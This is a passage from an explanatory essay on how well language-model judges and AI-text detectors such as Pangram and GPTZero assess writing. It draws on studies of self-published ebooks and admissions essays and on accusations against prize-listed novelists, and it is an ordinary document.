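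A model acting as a judge can give different answers to the same question. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 20 solutions to practical problems three times each and gave the same verdict all three times for only 40% of them, whereas three coin tosses would match 25% of the time. Asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" led to contradictory verdicts in about a fifth of cases. The test covered only 20 solutions and no stories, but anyone using a model to rank submissions should run it more than once.

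A badly chosen threshold can make a judge look worse than it is. In the same study, a film synopsis counted as creative only if Claude gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of 300 passed, so Claude's accuracy was 51%. Yet the human synopses averaged 2.69 and the machine ones 2.02, a difference of about one standard deviation. Claude could rank the two groups fairly well but rarely gave anything a high mark.

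Newer models and narrower questions bring automatic ratings closer to human ones. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that three early models' ratings had almost no correlation with experts' ratings on a test of creative writing. The experts themselves agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.41. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model judge matched human choices in 75% of pairs on the same test when it was given a reference story for comparison and told to analyse each story before rating it.

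In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated 200 stories on criteria such as whether the events were logical and the plot complete. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three people's ratings. One person's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two, so on these criteria the model was about as useful as one more human reader. Two smaller open models reached only 0.25 and 0.30.

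*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also reports that its judge agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other (89.9% against 91.6%). On quality, the judge fell slightly short of the agreement among people. These results support using a good current model for specific questions about a story, such as whether the plot holds together, but give much weaker support for asking it which story is the most creative.

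### The measures compared

| Measure | What it captures | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detector score | Resemblance to known machine writing | Matched people's choice in 47% of pairs of human texts |
| Writing quality reward model | Resemblance to prose that professional writers have edited | Matched people's choice in 67% of the same pairs, though other versions did much worse |
| N-gram novelty | How rare a phrase's word sequences are | Odds ratio of 1.96 for creativity, but 91% of highly novel phrases were not judged creative |
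| Creativity Index | Share of words outside phrases already on the web | Predicted experts' choices between human and machine imitations, but had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings |
| Repetitive grammar | How far a text's parts of speech can be compressed | Correlation of 0.29 with rated elaboration |
| Slop annotation | Specific faults, as marked by copy editors | Editors marked similar passages but disagreed on overall verdicts; no test on fiction |
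| Language model as judge | Whatever the prompt asks about, mixed with a taste for machine prose | About as close to human ratings of narrative structure as one more reader; weak at finding ill-fitting phrases |

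## Detector scores in publishing, literary prizes and admissions

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers knew who or what had written each text. Publishers, prize juries and universities usually don't. Researchers who survey thousands of books or essays have the same problem, but they can accept some errors on individual texts as long as their totals are about right, while an agent who drops a novelist over a detector score has to be right about that novelist.

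### Self-published novels on Amazon

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* covers 14,419 self-published ebooks of genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers excluded books that hardly ever sold, sampled at random from the rest, and obtained the full texts. A large publisher supplied daily sales figures. None of the books included a statement on whether they contained AI text.

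The study sorted the books into three groups by the share of windows of text that Pangram 3.3 did not label human. Books in the first group had no such windows, those with "light AI text" had up to 25%, and those with "substantial AI text" had more than 25%. The sales and revenue figures in the table cover pre-orders through 90 days after release.

| Pangram's result for the book | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
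|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, books in which Pangram detected substantial AI text sold a little over half as many copies as books in which it detected none. The 25% cut-off for "substantial" is arbitrary, so the researchers also tried others. Books with more than 10% AI text sold about 65% as many copies as the average book in the sample, and those with more than 50% sold about 53% as many.

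Some of these books still sold very well, with the most successful bringing in $643,000 from 80,431 copies. The share of sales from books with substantial AI text rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Over the period, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. Books with no AI text also earned less than before in seven of the eight genres, which the researchers interpret as a sign that AI books are diluting the market.

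Sales are a poor measure of prose quality because people buy a book before they have read most of it, and the cover, price, blurb and author's following all affect the decision. Ratings are a better measure. The researchers cite earlier work by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that books flagged from a 1,000-word preview had lower ratings as well as weaker sales. But readers who suspect AI may rate a book lower for that reason alone.

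The gap in sales may also have causes other than the writing. Books with substantial AI text tended to come out later, when each new book faced more competition. Some of their authors published dozens of books a year and may have promoted each one less. The sales data don't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Because the study only compares existing groups of books, it can't show how a particular novel would have sold if its author had written it without AI.

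For one part of the study, the researchers looked for expressions of five or more words that appeared in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge collection of web text. An example from the AI books is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such expressions covered 41.6% of the words in the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the 200 top-earning books with none, and 19.1% in 200 literary novels that had won or been up for major awards.

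The difference in phrase reuse between the award books and the self-published bestsellers without AI text is about four times the difference between the two groups of bestsellers. If reusing other books' phrases is a fault, the kind of book matters much more than Pangram's label. Genre fiction may rely more on familiar phrasing, and the researchers say this measure doesn't necessarily reflect literary quality.

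### Application essays before and after ChatGPT

Unlike the book survey, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* includes a large set of texts from before ChatGPT by the same kind of writer. The researchers analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. The table gives the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

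| Year of application | GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | Pangram: "AI" | Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% | 47.1% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% | 63.0% |

ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so nearly all the flags in the first three rows are probably false positives. The programme explicitly banned generative AI from 2023, yet the flag rate rose from about 1% to over half in three years. Chatbot habits that applicants may have picked up from their reading could hardly account for so large a rise.

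The two detectors differ by ten percentage points for 2025. Their false positive rates are too low to explain this, so either Pangram missed more AI essays or the companies define "AI" and "mixed" differently. The researchers also found that 865 essays lost their "AI" label when leftover headers, essay questions and formatting marks were removed. A university that scans applications without cleaning them first could accuse some applicants of using AI because of text they didn't write.

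To measure quality, the researchers had a language model grade every essay for grammar, style, clarity, voice and three other qualities. They weighted the grades to match the opinions of five admissions officers, and the combined grade correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average rating. By this measure, the essays improved markedly after ChatGPT's release, mainly in grammar, style and clarity. International applicants' essays improved the most.

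This comparison of years is useful because it doesn't depend on a detector. But the grader was a language model, and such models often rate machine prose higher. The researchers also left out 22 harsh ratings that officers gave essays they thought were very likely AI, which may have made the final measure more favorable to AI writing. Some of the improvement in content, such as evidence of leadership, had begun before ChatGPT.

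Applicants with flagged essays nevertheless did worse. Each flagged essay went with a drop of 7.7 percentage points in the chance of admission in 2023 and 2024. Many of these applicants differed from the others in grades, work experience and nationality, so the researchers used a method called double machine learning to take such differences into account. It predicts an applicant's chance of admission and number of flagged essays from about 400 characteristics, $X$, and then relates what is left over:

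$$Y-\hat{g}(X)=\theta\,[D-\hat{m}(X)]+\varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for an applicant who got in and 0 for one who didn't, and $D$ is the number of flagged essays. The functions $\hat{g}$ and $\hat{m}$ give the predictions, and $\theta$ is the effect of one more flagged essay, estimated at −0.015. If an applicant's characteristics predict one flagged essay and a 40% chance of admission, but GPTZero flags three, the estimated chance falls to 37%.

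About four-fifths of the raw gap therefore came from other differences between applicants. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical applicant with flagged essays. The flagged essays had higher average scores on the automated measure of writing quality, and this had hidden part of the penalty. Pangram's labels gave similar results. Differences that don't appear in an application could still explain some of the penalty, and adjusting for quality can distort the estimate because AI use changes the quality.

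The officers had no detector, so they must have been reacting to the prose or to something correlated with it. In an experiment, the five officers each read up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had flagged, and rated their quality and the likelihood of AI authorship on six-point scales. Their suspicions matched GPTZero's labels moderately well (an AUROC of 0.70). Nobody knew who had written the essays, so this figure measures agreement with a detector rather than accuracy.

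Among essays with the same automated grade, each one-step increase in an officer's suspicion of AI use was associated with a quality rating 0.12 points lower. Once the researchers accounted for the grade and the officer's suspicion, a GPTZero flag made no detectable difference to the rating. Applicants therefore had more to fear from an officer who thought their essay sounded like a chatbot than from features that only a detector could find. As with the poems in earlier experiments, officers may also have suspected AI because an essay was dull.

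These results contrast with those from fiction, where MFA-trained experts preferred human writing to ordinary chatbot prose. Most applicants aren't professional writers, and many write in a second language, so a chatbot can improve their essays in ways it couldn't improve a published novelist's work. An admissions office that treated a high score as a sign of poor writing would often have been wrong by the study's measure of quality.

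### Correcting a total but not a single verdict

A survey can allow for a detector's mistakes if it knows how common they are. Suppose that a share $p$ of the texts is really machine-written, and that the detector has a false positive rate $f$ and a false negative rate $m$. The share it flags, $q$, is made up of the machine texts that it catches and the human texts that it wrongly flags:

$$q=p(1-m)+(1-p)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

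GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the essays from 2025, and its false positive rate in the earlier years was about 0.2%. Correcting for false positives barely changes the estimated share of AI essays, which would be about 29.3% if GPTZero missed none. The share would be 32.5% if it missed 10% of the AI essays and 36.6% if it missed 20%. The miss rate is the main uncertainty, and the researchers couldn't measure it because they had no confirmed AI essays from applicants.

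Suppose GPTZero flags 2,940 of 10,000 such essays. If it misses no AI-written essays and has a false positive rate of 0.2%, about 14 of the flagged essays are by people. A researcher can correct for this by subtracting 14 from the total, but an admissions officer who has only the verdicts can't tell which applicants were wrongly flagged.

The average error rate may also be wrong for a particular writer. A detector that wrongly flags one essay in 500 may do so far more often for someone with an unusual style, or for a kind of text that was rare in its training data. These differences partly cancel out in a survey's total, provided that the texts used to measure the error rate resemble those in the survey, but they don't cancel out when the detector is used to judge one person.

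More writing by the same person can help in interpreting a flag. In 2022, Pangram labelled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed". If its mistakes had been independent, about 13% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one such label; the actual figure was 11.9%. The mistakes therefore fell mostly on different people, so several flagged essays by one applicant are much stronger evidence of AI use than one. Texts the writer published before ChatGPT are also a useful check, because flags on those would suggest that the writer's style triggers false flags.

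### The Caine Prize

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the 2026 Caine Prize for "The Blue Fighter", a story about a family during an economic collapse. Vauhini Vara accused him in *The Atlantic* of using AI. Vara wrote that Pangram had labelled the whole story AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem, according to Mutsaka's (2026) Associated Press report, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*.

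Kundizeza says the story is entirely his own work and draws on events in his life. He rejects the suggestion that differences from his earlier writing count against him, arguing that a writer can change style or improve over five years. He told the Associated Press that AI technology is biased against people who write about their own cultures.

The organisers opened a review on 11 October and published the result a month later. According to the Caine Prize statement, they interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the drafts' metadata (the information software stores about a file's history). Records of the story's development between April and June 2025 included four Word documents, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that Kundizeza had used generative AI to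 produce the story, and the award stands.

File records like these can show when someone worked on a document and for how long. They are less informative about where the sentences came from, since a person can type out or paste in text from elsewhere. The review also had other evidence, and it examined how this story was written, which can't be determined from a score. From 2027 the prize will require declarations about AI use and follow a published procedure when someone raises a concern.

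### The Goncourt list

Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die") follows a schoolteacher from Haiti across twelve countries to Canada. The novel had already won two prizes and was on the first list for the Prix Goncourt when an anonymous X account, @Pangramed, posted screenshots from Pangram on 21 September 2026 and claimed that AI had written almost all of it. In *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram’s Box*, De Vignemont (2026) identifies Samuel Fitoussi, a columnist for the conservative newspaper *Le Figaro*, as one of five people behind the account, and argues that the group had political reasons to bring down an immigrant author.

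The scores could be right whatever the accusers' motives, so other people's tests matter more. In *IA et littérature*, Clavey (2026) reports that *Libération* ran its own check with Pangram 4, which classified the text as entirely AI with some mixed passages. Clavey also describes fake Pangram results for Victor Hugo and Mary Shelley that circulated online, so a screenshot alone isn't good evidence of a score. De Vignemont reports that newsrooms got conflicting results from other detectors.

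Within days the Goncourt Academy removed the novel from its list of sixteen. The Academy called the book in all likelihood very largely the product of AI, in a statement quoted in Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). Its president, Philippe Claudel, later said that everything pointed the same way whichever detector was used, and also cited allegations of plagiarism, in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). His account is hard to reconcile with the conflicting results in the newsrooms, although different excerpts or software versions could explain the discrepancy. Agreement between detectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because detectors trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes.

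The Academy also had the other fifteen novels tested, and Claudel said they passed easily apart from a few trivial traces. The comparison was sensible because these books were also recent French literary fiction. But even if people wrote all fifteen unaided, finding no false positives among them is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 20%.

In October, Orélien's Canadian publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, said it had found traces of AI in the metadata of working documents for the novel, as Legouge (2026) reports in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*. Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien but said it could not establish exactly how he had used AI and might never know, according to *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026) by Entangled Text, a seller of AI writing software that also runs a news page. Such traces are valuable evidence because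 they are independent of the prose, but they could come from anything between a spelling check and a whole generated chapter.

Orélien denies the accusations and told Agence France-Presse, "I wrote this novel myself". Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the German publisher Rowohlt has since cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed AI use.

### A withdrawn debut and an admitted use of ChatGPT

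Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's *Wild Horse Country*, a love story set at a mustang sanctuary in Nevada, was never published. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe, withdrew it from submission in November 2026 after a British publisher's Pangram scan suggested AI use. Friedman writes that the publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House UK. According to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), the deals now being undone reportedly include a two-book offer from the German publisher Ullstein.

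Mertens had shown O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, she says that this material and her research show that she wrote the novel herself. She is taking legal advice.

Kathleen Schmidt, who shared O'Keefe's letter to colleagues on Substack, asks why Pangram flagged the novel when two other detectors had not. Pangram may have made a mistake, or the other two may have missed AI text. Pangram missed less AI text than its competitors in most of the accuracy tests, so the disagreement doesn't clear the author, but it doesn't confirm the flag either.

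Friedman argues that drafts prove very little. A writer can give a chatbot her notes and early chapters and ask it to fix a plot hole, improve the ending or quicken the pace, and the better her notes, the more useful the chatbot will be. Eleven drafts make it less likely that a novel came from a single prompt, but they don't rule out AI help with revision. An author who used no AI would have the same drafts and notes to offer, so if an agent regards them as worthless, the author has almost no way to answer a false flag.

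The newspaper *Aftenposten* and the broadcaster NRK reported that a detector called Skrivera flagged 72.5% of *Den siste saken*, a novel by the Norwegian crime writer Jørn Lier Horst, as likely AI-generated. Horst says he used ChatGPT for research and line edits, according to Entangled Text's *A 72.5% AI score for Jørn Lier Horst's bestseller* (2026), and his publisher, Bonnier, says he broke no rules. The disagreement is therefore about how much help he had and how much an author should disclose.

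Horst also says that Skrivera scored an article he wrote in his own defence at 72%. If he wrote the article without AI, the detector probably wrongly flags his style, and the novel's score is doubtful too. If he had the article edited the same way as the novel, both scores may reflect that editing. A better test would be to scan the crime novels he published before 2022.

In the four disputes, the consequences depended more on the institution than on the score. Kundizeza kept his prize even though Pangram had flagged nearly his whole story. Orélien lost his place on the Goncourt list within days, before his publisher had reported on the files. Mertens lost her agent, while Horst's publisher stood by him.

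### Choosing which text to scan

In these disputes, someone chose which author to check and which text to put into the detector. A reader tested only one section of deBoer's essay with Pangram and told him that it scored as 100% AI. DeBoer got the same result for that section, then paid for a licence and scanned the whole essay, which scored as 100% human.

DeBoer considers the results mutually exclusive, which isn't quite right because the surrounding text affects Pangram's labels. Still, Pangram reported high confidence both times. He says that in further informal trials he could get machine text classified as human by placing it inside human text, and human text classified as machine by placing it inside machine text.

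A determined critic could eventually find a passage by almost any prolific writer that a detector wrongly flags as AI-generated. If an essayist has published 500 pieces of 5,000 words, scanning all of them in 300-word sections takes about 8,300 scans. If each scan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false positive, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 57%. The critic can then post a screenshot of the flagged section and accurately state that the detector's error rate is 1 in 10,000. Readers would need to know about the other scans to judge the screenshot.

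Choosing whose work to test can also create unfairness. Mutsaka reports that Radical Books Collective, a group that organises literary events, said publicly that critics were targeting Black authors in AI scandals. Even a detector with the same error rates for everyone would produce more false accusations against one group if people scanned that group's work more often. The Goncourt Academy tested the other fifteen novels on its list only after the accusation against Orélien. Testing all sixteen before announcing the list would have treated the authors equally.

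### Accuracy figures and the case for screening

Many people who defend these accusations cite Pangram's accuracy. Emily Bender objects that accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, not the chance that a particular flag is right, and that it depends on the mix of texts in the test. In the earlier magazine example, reducing the number of machine-written stories from 100 to ten raises accuracy from 98.6% to 99.0%, but a much larger share of the flags is wrong.

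Bender also criticises a page on Pangram's website headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", because only Pangram's own scores support the claim. Her complaint is fair, since the detector's verdicts on prize-winning stories can't be evidence that those verdicts are right. Her criticisms are part of a larger argument about racism, in which software gives an appearance of objectivity to old doubts about whether Black authors wrote their own work.

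Sources also differ on the company's claimed error rate. De Vignemont gives it as 1 in 10,000, and The Week as 1 in 24,000. Both figures are averages over large collections of text, and neither was measured specifically on French novels by Haitian-Canadian authors or short stories from Zimbabwe.

The best argument for screening is compatible with most of this. Friedman says that people who call detectors unreliable usually rely on old information, use a weaker product or test very short passages. On a whole book, Pangram can show that one chapter looks human throughout and another looks entirely machine-written. An editor whose contract forbids AI text, and who has no other way to check for it, can use that pattern to ask the author about specific chapters instead of rejecting the book.

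The admissions study provides some of the independent evidence that Bender wants. She worried that texts in the company's own tests might have been in Pangram's training data, but private application essays are very unlikely to have been. In the three years before ChatGPT could have affected the essays, Pangram labelled about 0.1% or fewer of them "AI". The researchers also found no sign that GPTZero, their main detector, produced more false positives for international applicants. Essays about public service aren't fiction, but these results make it harder to dismiss the low error rates as a product of company testing.

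Bender's objection therefore applies more strongly to treating a flag as proof of AI use than to using it to decide which manuscripts deserve a closer look. Publishers can easily lose this distinction in practice. Friedman suggests that a publisher might say to a flagged author, "I can tell AI has been involved in some way", and ask how. A publisher who says this assumes that the detector is right, and an author who used no AI can only contradict it. If the publisher asked every author how they wrote their book before anyone scanned it, the score couldn't influence the answer.
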